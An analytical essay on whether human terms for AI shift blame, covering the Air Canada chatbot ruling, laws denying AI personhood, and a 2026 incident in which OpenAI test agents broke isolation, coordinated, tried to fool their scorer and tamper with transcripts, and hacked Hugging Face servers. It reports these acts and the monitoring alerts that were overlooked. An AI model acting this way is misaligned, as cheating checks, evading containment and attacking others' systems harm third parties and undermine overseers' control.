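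According to the decision by tribunal member Christopher Rivers, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Rivers summed up this position as treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that "a remarkable submission". Many accounts attribute his summary to the airline itself. The airline's actual argument was bolder, because it would also have excused the airline when a human employee gave a customer the wrong fare. Air Canada did not explain why it believed this.

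Rivers replied that a chatbot is just part of the airline's website, and that it makes no difference whether information comes from a chatbot or an ordinary page. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. The airline had to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. The lawyer Barry Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, saw the decision as confirming a well-established principle about organisations' responsibility.

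The decision is a weak precedent. Other courts don't have to follow it, and the airline sent an employee to argue its case. The law firm Lenczner Slaght (2024) noted that there seems to have been no evidence about the type of chatbot or who designed it. Rivers's comparison with a web page also works less well for newer chatbots, because airline staff write each sentence on a page and can check it, but nobody writes or checks a language model's replies in advance. A better-prepared company might have shown that it had tested its chatbot thoroughly and that mistakes were very rare, then argued that it had taken reasonable care. Describing the chatbot as part of a website would not answer that argument.

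### California's ban on one defence

Since 1 January 2026, California has barred people and companies sued over an AI system they developed, modified or used from arguing that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The rule is section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, added by Assembly Bill 316, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025. In *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, the bill's author, described it as a simple guardrail and mentioned cases in which AI had coaxed children into harming themselves.

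The bill changed less than its purpose suggests. An analysis for the California Legislature (2025) points out that Californians already had to pay for injuries they caused through a lack of ordinary care. The law firm Baker Botts describes the ban as narrow, though it says some developers had tried the defence. A defendant can still dispute that the system caused the harm, argue that nobody could have foreseen it, or blame someone else, such as a customer who misused the product.

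Foreseeability may be the difficult part. A company barred from arguing that "the agent acted autonomously" can still argue that no careful developer would have expected what the agent did, and it might support both arguments with the same evidence. Matthias used almost the same reasoning about the galloping robot dog when he described a responsibility gap. The legislature has left judges to distinguish the forbidden argument from the permitted one.

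The law's wording is also slight evidence against the critics of human terms. It defines AI as a system that "varies in its level of autonomy", which implies that a machine can act autonomously, but it does not excuse anyone for that reason. Baker Botts likewise writes that computers are "making decisions" and concludes that the people behind them must be accountable.

### Laws that deny AI personhood

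Other American states have gone further and declared that an AI system is not a person. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Tennessee followed in April 2026, when it excluded AI from the meaning of "person" throughout its laws, according to the legislation tracker FastDemocracy and the law firm Orrick. Elsewhere such proposals have made less progress:

- **Oklahoma.** The House of Representatives passed a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reported in June that the state had adopted almost no AI rules. The bill's sponsor, Cody Maynard, hoped to bring some of his ideas back.
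- **Ohio.** House Bill 469 has not got out of committee, according to the Ohio General Assembly's *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood*.
- **Kentucky.** In September 2026 Representative Adrielle Camuel proposed that AI should be neither a person nor a shield from criminal liability, as reported by James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*.

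Sponsors of bills that deny AI personhood often mention liability. *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (Evans, 2025) explains that the Ohio bill would in effect abolish the defence that "the AI did it". SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* quotes Maynard telling a reporter that AI is a man-made tool and should not have "any more rights than a hammer would".

Comparing AI to a hammer also affects who is held liable for harm. When somebody swings a hammer carelessly, the victim sues that person and not the manufacturer. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* similarly makes "the owner or user who directed or employed the AI" responsible for harm. A developer would be liable for defects and negligence, but not merely because a customer misused the system. That division may be sensible, but it is a decision about which humans should be liable, and the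 bill's title mentions only personhood and sentience. In the experiment about the computer's portrait, describing the AI as a tool likewise shifted responsibility towards the person who used it.

Under one clause of the Ohio bill, calling a system "aligned", "ethically trained" or "value locked" would not by itself reduce the liability of its owner or developer.

Tony Rost, who directs the organisation The Harder Problem, opposes these laws in The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). He accepts that companies should not be able to shift liability onto their software, but objects that many of the bills also settle permanently whether AI can be conscious, with no provision for reviewing the science. He cites a survey of 582 AI researchers whose median estimate was a 25 to 30% chance that AI systems would have some form of inner experience within a decade.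 He suggests that such laws should expire after ten years unless legislators renew them.

Rost is right that liability and consciousness are separate questions. A corporation is a legal person that can own property, sign contracts and be sued, though nobody thinks it feels anything. An AI system with that status could in principle pay for the harm it did. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to study, as a long-term possibility, a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would have to make good any damage they caused. More than 150 experts in robotics, law and other fields signed an open letter against the idea in 2018, and the Commission never proposed it. In October 2020 Parliament itself said that AI systems did not need legal personality. The EU has since extended its product liability rules to software, so manufacturers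 will be liable for defects in products sold after 9 December 2026.

The idea of legal personhood for AI has not disappeared, and economists have a clearer objection to it than the comparison with a hammer. Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) reproduces the summary of a paper by Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank, who treats personhood as a form of limited liability. An injured person could claim only what the AI entity owned. If a company ran 1,000 delivery robots, each a legal person with $1,000 in assets, and one caused $100,000 in damage, the victim would get only $1,000. Zucca points out that AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so owners can divide their business among as many as they like. Many entities may also run on the same model, so a single defect could make them all cause harm at once.

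But an owner can already put each robot in a separate company, and banning AI personhood doesn't prevent that. The Ohio bill would address this by letting a victim hold the parent company liable if, for example, it had deliberately underfunded the subsidiary.

### Employees, dogs and hammers

The debate about personhood can give the impression that the law has never had to deal with a decision-maker that can't pay for its own mistakes. It has done so for centuries. In most common-law countries, including the United States, the rules are roughly these:

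| If the law treats an AI system like | Who usually pays | What the victim has to show |
|---|---|---|
| An employee | The employer | The employee did something wrong in the course of the job |
| An independent contractor | The contractor | The contractor did something wrong |
| A wild animal | Its keeper | The animal caused the injury |
| A tool | The user | The user was careless |
| A product | The manufacturer | The product was defective |

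A dog decides to bite in as full a sense as any AI system decides anything, but in California its owner generally has to pay for the bite, even if the dog had never bitten anyone before. The rules for dogs vary from place to place and have many exceptions.

Employees reason, choose and sometimes disobey, but an employer is liable for their mistakes at work even if it chose and supervised them carefully. This makes "employee" a risky word for a company that wants to avoid blame. If a court took the word seriously, the company could lose a case it would have won by calling the software a tool and showing that it had used it carefully. Air Canada would probably have lost under either description.

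"Independent contractor" is the human comparison that would help such a company most. Someone who hires an outside builder is usually not liable if the builder carelessly injures a neighbour, but the neighbour can sue the builder, and builders have money or insurance. Software has neither, so a court that accepted the comparison would leave the victim with nobody to sue except the developer.

If the law treats an AI like an employee, a victim has to show that the AI did something wrong, which can be difficult. If a chatbot misstates a fare, a court can ask whether a competent clerk would have made the same mistake. The right standard is less clear for an AI agent that does work no person could do, such as reviewing millions of transactions in an hour.

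These rules only help people who make a claim. Moffatt, who had no lawyer, spent more than a year trying to get $880 back from the airline and won $650.88 in damages. A customer who accepted that only the chatbot was to blame would have had no reason to go to a tribunal.

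## Are the human words accurate? The dispute over OpenAI's agents in 2026

In the summer of 2026, a cyberattack by OpenAI's agents started a public argument about whether words such as "wanted", "sacrificed" and "civilization" describe AI systems accurately, and whether they excuse the company. A court can make an owner pay for a dog bite without asking what the dog was thinking, but anyone who has to predict what the dog will do next does need to ask. The same is true of AI systems.

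In July OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could break into software, with some of their safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, and the other was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. Tens of thousands of agents worked on a collection of security puzzles called ExploitGym. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. Between 8 and 13 July they sent more than 70,000 messages and files, many about ways to cheat on the test. About 700 joined in breaking into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and most of them seem to have been looking for information about how OpenAI's software would score them.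 Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing its source. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and disclosed two days later that its own models were behind the attack.

METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, investigated with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR and OpenAI each published a report in late August. In its report, OpenAI called the agents' actions "unintended" and a "byproduct" of their attempts to solve the test.

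On 29 August Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, retold the story for a general audience. Gizmodo's *Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate* describes his account as a drama in which three "civilizations" of agents rose and fell, with two important agents nicknamed Philip and Alexander after the kings of Macedon. Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* (2026) quotes other phrases of his, including "Brave comrades", "Kamikaze watchers" and an AI "delighted" by an "underground brotherhood". Critics objected at once, and Patel replied in an addendum that human language seemed "entirely natural and appropriate" to anyone who had read the agents' messages. He added that if he met an alien species that behaved like this, he would not hesitate to call it a civilization.

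### Civilization, sacrifice, delight

Olson (2026) pointed out in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* that neither official report uses the word "civilizations". The METR investigators did use many other human terms, writing of agents that volunteered, recruited, apologised and showed altruism towards their peers. The agents' own messages and written reasoning contain the words "collective", "swarm" and "sacrifice".

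Some of what the agents did does resemble an organisation. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. They set up mailboxes, gave each shared job an owner, and let other agents stop a job by posting HOLD or VETO. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing important messages cryptographically. The agent that had started the board sent its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer then gave hundreds of assignments to other agents. METR traced 30 randomly chosen agents and found that 9 had received work that originated with this coordinator.

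The same records show that the agents were loosely organised. One agent announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it. Another wrongly predicted when the agents' computers would next restart and warned everyone to prepare. By 13 July the agents had not found a general way to fool the scorer, the aim of most of the large projects. Most of the activity took place within four days.

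METR also warned that the AI-written summaries it relied on might exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated OpenAI's agents were. Its three investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices to review more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of words long, so they had other AI agents do most of the reading. These ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and the investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about.

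"Civilization" suggests conquest, which the evidence does not support even if METR's picture is right. Semafor's *OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack reveals questions about AI predictability* (2026) observed that people mainly know ancient civilizations for conquering, so the word implies that humanity is next. "Organisation" would cover the mailboxes and the assignments without that implication.

Patel's defence relies on the word "sacrifice", which overstates what many of the agents gave up. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably end their run or ruin their own task, to find out how the scorer worked and tell the others. The investigators called these "self-risking experiments" in their full report, although Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, used "sacrificial" agents, in quotation marks, in a summary under the same title. Many of the volunteers had little to lose. They believed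 that the scorer would disqualify any agent that had seen the answer by illegitimate means, and they called such agents "poisoned". One poisoned agent with a very large budget left hesitated to give up its chance, then reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

Other cases fit the word "kamikaze" better. One agent promised to take part, then tried to delay for two hours. Another agent told it that it was poisoned anyway and that the result would help hundreds. The reluctant agent wrote that its "gut" was against it but that fairness was in favour, and decided to go ahead. However, the agent that had first proposed one kind of experiment dropped its own version minutes before submitting its answer, because it put the risk to its task above the benefit to the group. The word is misleading even where it fits better, because a kamikaze pilot dies, whereas an agent's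 run was going to end soon anyway and the same model was still running in thousands of other places.

In *Import AI 471*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) saw in the agents' behaviour "a kind of selflessness" that made them a frightening opponent. He also quoted the METR investigator Ajeya Cotra, who wrote that agents often wanted to help their peers even when this did nothing for their own task. METR had an AI system read the written reasoning of 100 agents and label their reasons for joining the attack on Hugging Face. An agent could have several reasons, and the investigators did not have time to check the labels in detail.

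| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or earlier attempts in private datasets | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective | 21 |

Helping others was a motive in these records, but only a minority of agents joined the attack for that reason. Almost every agent wanted information that would help with its own test as well as everybody else's.

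Patel's "delighted" raises a different problem because it names a feeling. An agent that discovered the message board wrote "OH MY GOD!" Rao, who thinks the evidence is stranger than either "AI civilization" or "bad sandbox" implies, commented that such language does not prove that anything felt excited, only that the system represents a discovery in words that excited people use. Gizmodo's reporter made the same distinction and admitted using "groupthink" and "altruism" in earlier coverage without meaning that the agents were conscious.

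That human language felt natural to Patel is weak evidence by itself that the words are accurate, because people also find such language natural in far simpler cases. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes a classic experiment by Heider and Simmel in which people watched triangles and circles move around a screen and saw pursuit, fear and escape. Patel therefore needs his other argument, that the behaviour makes no sense without ideas such as intention and collaboration.

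### What "rogue" leaves out

The complaint about blame began before Patel wrote about it. On 23 July, NPR's headline was *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*. Johannes Klingebiel, a researcher at Media Lab Bayern in Germany, described the effect in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*: "it went rogue, so it’s not us to blame, it’s the model." The Verge's *The rise of AI ‘civilizations’ and the fall of corporate responsibility* later described a "linguistic battlefield" where word choice can shift responsibility for the attack from the company to its software.

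The economist Christian Catalini told Patel to stop anthropomorphising because it directs attention to the wrong problem. In his view, the models did not want to escape. The laboratories are in a race, and their strongest incentive is to avoid anything that slows them down, including security. The neuroscientist Anil Seth likewise worried that Patel's story could distract people from lax containment and testing. Ann Dooms, who teaches at the Brussels university VUB, wrote in the newspaper *De Tijd*, according to the university, that anthropomorphism shields serious technical blunders from scrutiny and even earns OpenAI admiration.

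Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue*, an essay by the artist and researcher Eryk Salvaggio, makes the argument in the most detail. Salvaggio points out that OpenAI turned off the models' safety mechanisms, left a connection through which they could reach the internet, and gave them tasks with no answer. Of the 898 puzzles, 198 have never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed were among those 198. Salvaggio suggests "off leash" instead of "rogue".

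OpenAI's own report supports much of this, but the impossible tasks were included by accident because, as METR explains, it is often hard to tell whether a particular flaw can be exploited. "Off leash" also leaves out that the agents had been told to use one specified flaw and that any other approach would fail. METR found that agents often wrote that the attack went beyond their task. One noted this and added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One agent recognised the activity as malicious and decided to stay out of it, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it would be social engineering. "Rogue" is therefore partly right, since the agents knowingly broke their instructions, but it is misleading about their aim, because they were still trying to get the score that OpenAI had told them to get.

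Salvaggio goes easy on OpenAI in one respect, by writing that it did not even monitor the test. In fact the company had warnings:

- **May.** Agents in training began leaving each other notes, and a team at OpenAI saw some of this and some forbidden internet access.
- **27 June.** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to agents working on ExploitGym that were using an improvised message board, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
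- **4 July.** The agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI took it offline, found that agents had gained administrator access, and fixed what it had found.
- **7 July.** OpenAI resumed its security tests, and the agents set up a new board the next day.

OpenAI admitted that the leaders handling incidents had not understood the significance of messages between the agents, and that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. A company that saw warnings and carried on bears more responsibility than one that saw none. Both "the models went rogue" and "OpenAI wasn't watching" leave out that OpenAI had warnings and could have responded sooner.

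Salvaggio also objects to counting 1,200 agents as 1,200 individuals because, he says, they are one model run 1,200 times. He calls them a "stochastic flock", after "stochastic parrot", a term critics use for language models that recombine patterns from their training data. Agents with the same training tend to make the same mistakes, so adding more may bring little new judgement. His point is a useful correction to the word "civilization", although there were two models, with the research model accounting for about 95% of the activity. It explains less about the division of labour, because identical models that start from different tasks and messages can do quite different things. Here some agents coordinated, some tested, some refused and some quarrelled.

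Critics of human terms find them hard to avoid. In *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'*, published in Columbia Journalism Review, Anika Collier Navaroli compared the agents to a child in her family who worked out a hotel's Wi-Fi password from a room number and a surname. She concluded that the child had not gone rogue but merely had good pattern recognition and a lot of motivation. Motivation is also a human term, and it is what makes the agents' persistence understandable in her comparison.

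### Does the story lead to bad rules?

Another objection is that this way of talking invites irrational regulation, as Leif Weatherby, a scholar of literature and technology, argued in the *New York Times* in October 2026. Seth described one way this could happen. People who hear human qualities attributed to machines without experience may conclude that the machines are conscious and deserve legal rights. Lawmakers who imagine conquest by a hostile civilization might also spend their time on the risk of human extinction while nobody checks how a company contains its tests.

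However, human terms can also point to the right precaution. OpenAI's report warns that attackers may adopt "autonomous offensive agent collectives", and that communication between agents, though not bad in itself, can create risk. Both warnings depend on noticing that the agents cooperated. It would be reasonable to require companies to check whether supposedly separate agents can reach each other, and the word "cooperate" suggests such a rule more readily than "malfunction" does.

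Playing down the attack also has a drawback. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* called it the first publicly known case in which an autonomous system of AI agents designed and carried out such an attack, and complained that few people seemed ready to accept what that implied. Fortune (2026) agreed with the critics that OpenAI must remain accountable, but defended the human words in this case because they helped people without technical training, who ought to be worried about the attack, understand it.

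### The case for treating agents as human-like

Sean Goedecke, a software engineer, made a stronger claim in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents* (2026), that human terms are better for predicting what agents do. Goedecke listed four things agents did in the attack: they persuaded others to sacrifice themselves, worked on projects that benefited only the collective, formed a hierarchy of planners and executors, and sometimes argued or refused. Goedecke argued that none of this would seem strange to someone who expects agents to be broadly human-like, while someone who regards them as mere programs needs a new theory for each behaviour.

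His argument relies on what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance. Taking this stance means treating a system as if it had beliefs and goals, predicting what it would do given them, and checking the prediction. Dennett contrasted this with predicting from a system's physical make-up or from its design. Nobody can predict a chess program's next move from the voltages in its chips, and few people could do it by reading the code. Goedecke's example is the chess program Stockfish. "Stockfish is trying to protect its king" explains a move much better than saying that it multiplied some numbers. He also notes that people say Amazon "wants" something without thinking that a company has feelings.

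The July records contain a better example than any of Goedecke's, because it involves a false belief. The agents had worked out the answers to their puzzles within hours, and could have submitted them for a perfect score, since OpenAI did not check how they had found them. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that a scorer would read the record of their actions and disqualify cheats, so they spent days looking for ways to fake or alter the record. "The agents believed that a scorer would check" explains all of this work, including odd details such as their warnings to newcomers not to look at the answers. A description in terms of probabilities and tokens would be true but would not lead anyone to expect this behavior.

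Human terms predicted other things less well. People in large groups often let others do the work, but METR did not notice agents doing this. Among 1,200 people who knew that a break-in was wrong, at least one would probably have told somebody outside. METR's search found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them tried. Salvaggio's comparison to a flock predicts both results better, since agents with the same training are likely to share habits and blind spots. One researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which would explain their behavior by how they were designed.

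Goedecke and Salvaggio were both explaining an attack that had already happened, which is easier than predicting one. Goedecke answers that people who regard AI as human-like had arguably predicted self-sacrificing agents by 2009. But the essay he links to asks whether a society of perfectly rational people could defend itself in a war, so it is more about cooperation among ideal reasoners than about AI. Cotra, who describes agents in human terms, wrote that the incident was far more severe than she had expected. In a fair test, each side would write down in advance what it expects a new group of agents to do.

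Willison (2025) quotes a more modest version of the defence from Ethan Mollick, a management professor who writes about AI. Mollick said in 2024 that he used "thinks" and "decides" as metaphors when describing AI, but that AI is easiest to work with if one pictures it as "an alien person". A picture can lead to useful predictions without being true. Sailors, for example, navigate by treating the stars as points on a rotating sphere.

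### Anthropodenial

The primatologist Frans de Waal invented the word "anthropodenial" for the opposite error to anthropomorphism, a refusal to see humanlike characteristics in other animals. His 1997 essay *Are We in Anthropodenial?* begins with a chimpanzee called Georgia, who would fill her mouth with water when she saw visitors coming, mingle with the other chimpanzees, sometimes for minutes, and then spray the visitors. A scientist who fears anthropomorphism might report only that Georgia took in water and later expelled it, which is accurate but omits that she was waiting to spray the visitors.

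De Waal preferred the human description mainly because of evolution. If two closely related species behave alike in similar circumstances, the simplest explanation is that they have similar mental processes, because otherwise evolution would have had to produce the same behaviour in two different ways. This argument doesn't apply to AI systems, which share no ancestors with people. Goedecke offers a different argument: models learn from human text and companies then train them to have a personality, so they tend to act in human ways. This is a reason to expect similar behaviour but a much weaker reason to expect similar processes, since a model can learn to write what a frightened person would write without having anything like fear.

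The philosopher Henry Shevlin has warned of "insufficient anthropomorphism". The alert of 27 June may be an example. Staff found a message board and agents probing the network, but let the test continue. A report that "hundreds of agents are cooperating to cheat and are looking for a way out" might have alarmed somebody more than a report of unusual network traffic. Nobody has published the words the staff used, so this is a guess.

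Other comparisons are to animals rather than to humans or machines. The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* compares the agents to a bear. Like "rogue", which people also use for elephants, this makes the agents sound wild, but a captive bear has a keeper who is responsible for it.

### Is it scheming?

Before the attack, the fiercest dispute about accuracy was over the word "scheming". AI safety researchers say an AI system is scheming when it covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, many of them at the UK AI Security Institute, criticised research on scheming and compared it with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language.

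Some of those researchers had reported that chimpanzees could combine signs into new phrases. In a famous anecdote, Washoe signed "water" and "bird" near a swan. She may have been naming the swan, or naming some water and then a bird. The psychologist Herbert Terrace raised a chimpanzee called Nim and at first believed he was producing sentences, but when Terrace studied the videos, he found that Nim was mostly repeating signs his teachers had just made. Summerfield and colleagues saw the same three faults in work on scheming: researchers attributed human traits too readily, relied on anecdotes, and lacked a strong theory of what they were looking for. They asked for more rigorous experiments before anyone used words that imply intentions.

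The evidence from the July attack answers part of this criticism. It goes beyond a few striking anecdotes, because METR could count cases across about 1,300 transcripts. At least 96 transcripts contained records that an agent had deliberately faked, and at least a fifth of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with their records. Researchers also had not set up the situation to tempt the models. But METR could not run the research model, so it could not do a controlled experiment, such as giving agents solvable puzzles to see whether they still cheated.

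"Scheming" fits the attack only partly. The agents' goals were not what OpenAI intended, and their plans were elaborate. But they were trying to deceive an automatic scorer, which did not actually check what they feared it would. METR found only rare and weak signs that they wanted to deceive people. The clearest were bland, misleading descriptions that agents attached to malicious files they had sent to Hugging Face. The agents also wrote out their plans in their reasoning, which OpenAI had kept, and made little effort to hide them. "Cheating" describes most of this better.

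The comparison with apes can also support the other side. After Terrace's criticism, many scientists lost interest in ape language. But researchers later found that Kanzi, a bonobo who had learned partly by watching his mother's lessons, could respond correctly to hundreds of spoken English requests he had not heard before. Terrace was right about Nim's sentences, but those who concluded that apes understood nothing went too far.

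### "It doesn't really reason"

People who object to the word "reasoning" can no longer make their case by pointing to simple problems that language models get wrong, as they did for years. Goedecke's site describes AI solutions to long-standing mathematical problems as a trickle in 2024 and 2025 and a flood in 2026, and in November 2026 mathematicians had an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in the subject. Models still make mistakes, but failing at hard tasks no longer shows that they do not reason.

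McDermott's renaming test gives the same result. If engineers had given the name G0034 to the text a model writes before its answer, a reader who followed that text step by step to a correct new proof would still be inclined to call it reasoning. The objection to the word therefore has to be about how the model reaches the proof. Salvaggio accepts that models reach answers, and says that the language is itself the reasoning, a kind of path-finding through text, and not an expression of reasoning that happens somewhere else. That leaves open whether path-finding through text can be reasoning, since a mathematician working with pencil and paper also depends on what is already on the page.

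Language Log's *Annals of Anthropomorphism* reprints a summary by Adrian de Wynter, who built a simple neural network inside the computer game *Age of Empires II*. De Wynter points out that conclusions about human attributes in language models could be wrong, though he does not argue that the models lack them, because any sufficiently powerful system, even one made of LEGO, could present the same attributes. How much this objection matters should depend on the attribute. A LEGO calculator would really add, and a LEGO machine that proved theorems might really be reasoning, but its proofs would not help to show whether it could feel delight.

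Freire and colleagues draw a similar distinction. They hold that current systems can display abilities that justify "as-if" talk of goals, memory or inference, but that any further claim, of consciousness or moral competence, has to be judged separately for each ability. The evidence from July supports "believed", "cooperated" and "cheated" in the as-if sense, but gives mixed support to "sacrificed" and almost none to "delighted".

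### Accurate words that still hide people

Most of the quarrel ran two questions together, namely whether a term describes the agents' behaviour well and whether it hides who was responsible. The answers can differ:

| Sentence | Does it describe the behaviour well? | Does it show who was responsible? |
|---|---|---|
| "The AI went rogue" | Partly: the agents broke their instructions but kept pursuing the score | No |
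| "The agents cooperated to break into Hugging Face" | Yes | No |
| "A security test malfunctioned" | No: it leaves out the cooperation | No |
| "OpenAI hacked Hugging Face" | No: it suggests that the company meant to do it | Yes |
| "OpenAI's agents cooperated to break into Hugging Face after the company had let the tests go on despite warnings" | Yes | Yes |

The plain technical sentence about a malfunction hides the company most, so removing human terms would not bring the company back into view. Writers can do that by naming the company, whether or not they say the agents cooperated. As Goedecke argues, if a group of overenthusiastic interns at OpenAI had hacked Hugging Face, nobody would need to show that interns lack minds before blaming OpenAI.

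The comparison with interns shows that describing AI in human terms does not logically excuse a company, but readers may not draw that conclusion. In the experiments on the computer's portrait and the "AI employee", wording changed how some people assigned responsibility, though not always by shifting it towards the machine. No experiment has yet tested how Patel's story and an official report affect readers' views of OpenAI.

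On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. The state's lawyers sought to hold the company responsible despite months of headlines about rogue models and an acclaimed story about civilizations. That counts against the strongest version of the critics' claim, that human words make companies disappear from view. It is weaker evidence about the public, because lawyers are trained to look for a defendant who can pay. The lawsuit also does not establish that OpenAI was at fault.

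"Foreseeable" is the word in the complaint that human terms could affect most. If OpenAI argues that nobody could have expected the attack, "unprecedented", its own word for the attack in July, may help it more than "rogue". Goedecke's defence of human terms would help the state, because if treating agents as human-like would have led people to expect them to cooperate, break rules and persist with an impossible task, a careful company could have seen the attack coming. The state also has a simpler argument that doesn't depend on any theory of what agents are like, because OpenAI's agents had already set up message boards in May and June.

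## Whose interests do the words serve?

California and OpenAI each have an interest in how people describe the July attack. Critics suspect that such interests explain much of the vocabulary people use for AI, and that human terms spread because they help companies sell products. Counting who uses these terms is one way to check.

Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *AnthroScore*, built an automatic measure. It takes a sentence such as "The model struggles with long documents", hides "the model", and has a language model estimate which words could fill the gap. If "he" or "she" would fit well, the sentence treats the system like a person. The score compares the two kinds of pronoun:

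> A = ln (probability of a human pronoun ÷ probability of a non-human pronoun)

A score of 0 means that a human pronoun and "it" are equally likely, and a score of 1 means that a human pronoun is about 2.7 times as likely. The average in a random sample of sentences was −3.28, which makes "it" about 27 times as likely as "he" or "she". The researchers scored the abstracts of about 600,000 computer science and statistics papers from 2007 to 2023, and the headlines of almost 14,000 news articles that cited some of those papers. Headlines scored higher than abstracts, but only the abstracts' scores rose significantly over time.

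The increase continued after ChatGPT appeared. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, measured the share of abstracts with at least one sentence scoring above 0. From January 2023 to December 2024, that share rose from 34% to 40% among computer science papers and from just over 40% to 48% among papers on large language models.

A pronoun test can misread a sentence. One news sentence with a high score stated that language models "don't actually think". Shardlow, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Supervised Approaches to the Detection of Anthropomorphic Language*, had people do the labelling instead, and found a correlation of only 0.19 between AnthroScore and the human ratings. Their annotators read about 600 abstracts from a 2022 conference on language technology and 49 news articles from 2023. Of the 4,340 claims in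 these texts, 77% contained no human wording. Another 19% used words like "learnt", which specialists take in a technical sense, and fewer than 4% used words like "understands" or "knows". Yet 43 of the 49 news articles contained some human wording, as did 64% of the abstracts. (The paper's summary gives 74%, but its detailed counts come to the lower figure.)

Jo Mackiewicz and Jeanine Aune of Iowa State University searched a news collection of more than 20 billion words from 20 countries for "AI" and "ChatGPT" paired with mental verbs such as "learns", "means" and "knows". These pairs were uncommon, and many were harmless in context. "It's the exact opposite of what I was expecting," Aune told Draisey (2026), in *Iowa State University researchers dive into language that humanizes AI systems*. The search covered only mental verbs, so it would have missed "assistant", "coworker" and "went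 rogue".

Critics and defenders can both cite accurate figures, because nearly every news article about AI uses human terms but most sentences don't. None of these studies counted advertisements, so they can't show whether sellers use human terms more than other people do. They show that the terms are common among people with nothing to sell. In computational linguistics, Ibrahim and Cheng found some of the highest rates in papers on ethics, a field that includes many of the industry's critics.

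Researchers also have a practical reason to talk this way. Models often do better when a user tells them to "think step by step" or to imagine being someone else. Cheng and colleagues call this a double bind, because the wording that often gets better results also encourages misconceptions.

### Companies that sell AI

The word "reasoning" is valuable to companies that sell language models. LaCroix and colleagues point out that the technical reports on OpenAI's GPT-4 and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 credit chain-of-thought text with improving the models' "reasoning capabilities", by which they mean higher scores on standard tests. Some models have a setting called "enable_thinking", which makes them write longer answers. Developers generally charge by the amount of text, including this extra text, and customers may be more willing to wait and pay for "thinking" than for a longer answer.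 But the extra text does help models solve harder problems, so sellers would have a good reason to advertise it whatever they called it.

Calling a model an "agent" suggests that it can do more than answer questions. In 2024, Google introduced Gemini 2.0 as a model for a "new agentic era". In their 2025 paper *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle object to the idea that each new model has more agency than the last. They draw on anthropologists, who treat agency as something people attribute to one another in particular situations, not as a quantity someone can possess. Like LaCroix and colleagues, they suspect that the word could help companies avoid blame.

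Timaite and Castelle describe an incentive, writing only that companies "may in the near future seek to avoid blame". In the closest case so far, Air Canada's, the company lost. Their theory also leaves out that a program's ability to delete a customer's files without asking doesn't depend on whether people regard it as an agent. Buyers need a word that distinguishes programs that can do this from those that can't, and most sellers use "agent".

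### Employers

Sellers and employers often use the same words. Wiles and colleagues collected several examples. Microsoft has marketed autonomous agents as a way to "scale your team", the bank BNY has reported that "digital employees" work on its payments team, and Amazon's customer service business has promoted "intelligent teammates". An executive at a logistics company said in an interview that its AI agent, which the researchers call Orion, had a job description and performance targets "just like anyone else". A vendor that sells a "digital employee" can invite customers to compare its price with a salary instead of the price of other software.

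The vocabulary can be informative. Wiles and colleagues describe an invented finance department with an AI employee named Heath Ledger. It matches invoices to orders, asks for missing documents and schedules routine payments, but only a human manager can release the money. Putting the AI on the organisational chart lets colleagues know where to send an invoice.

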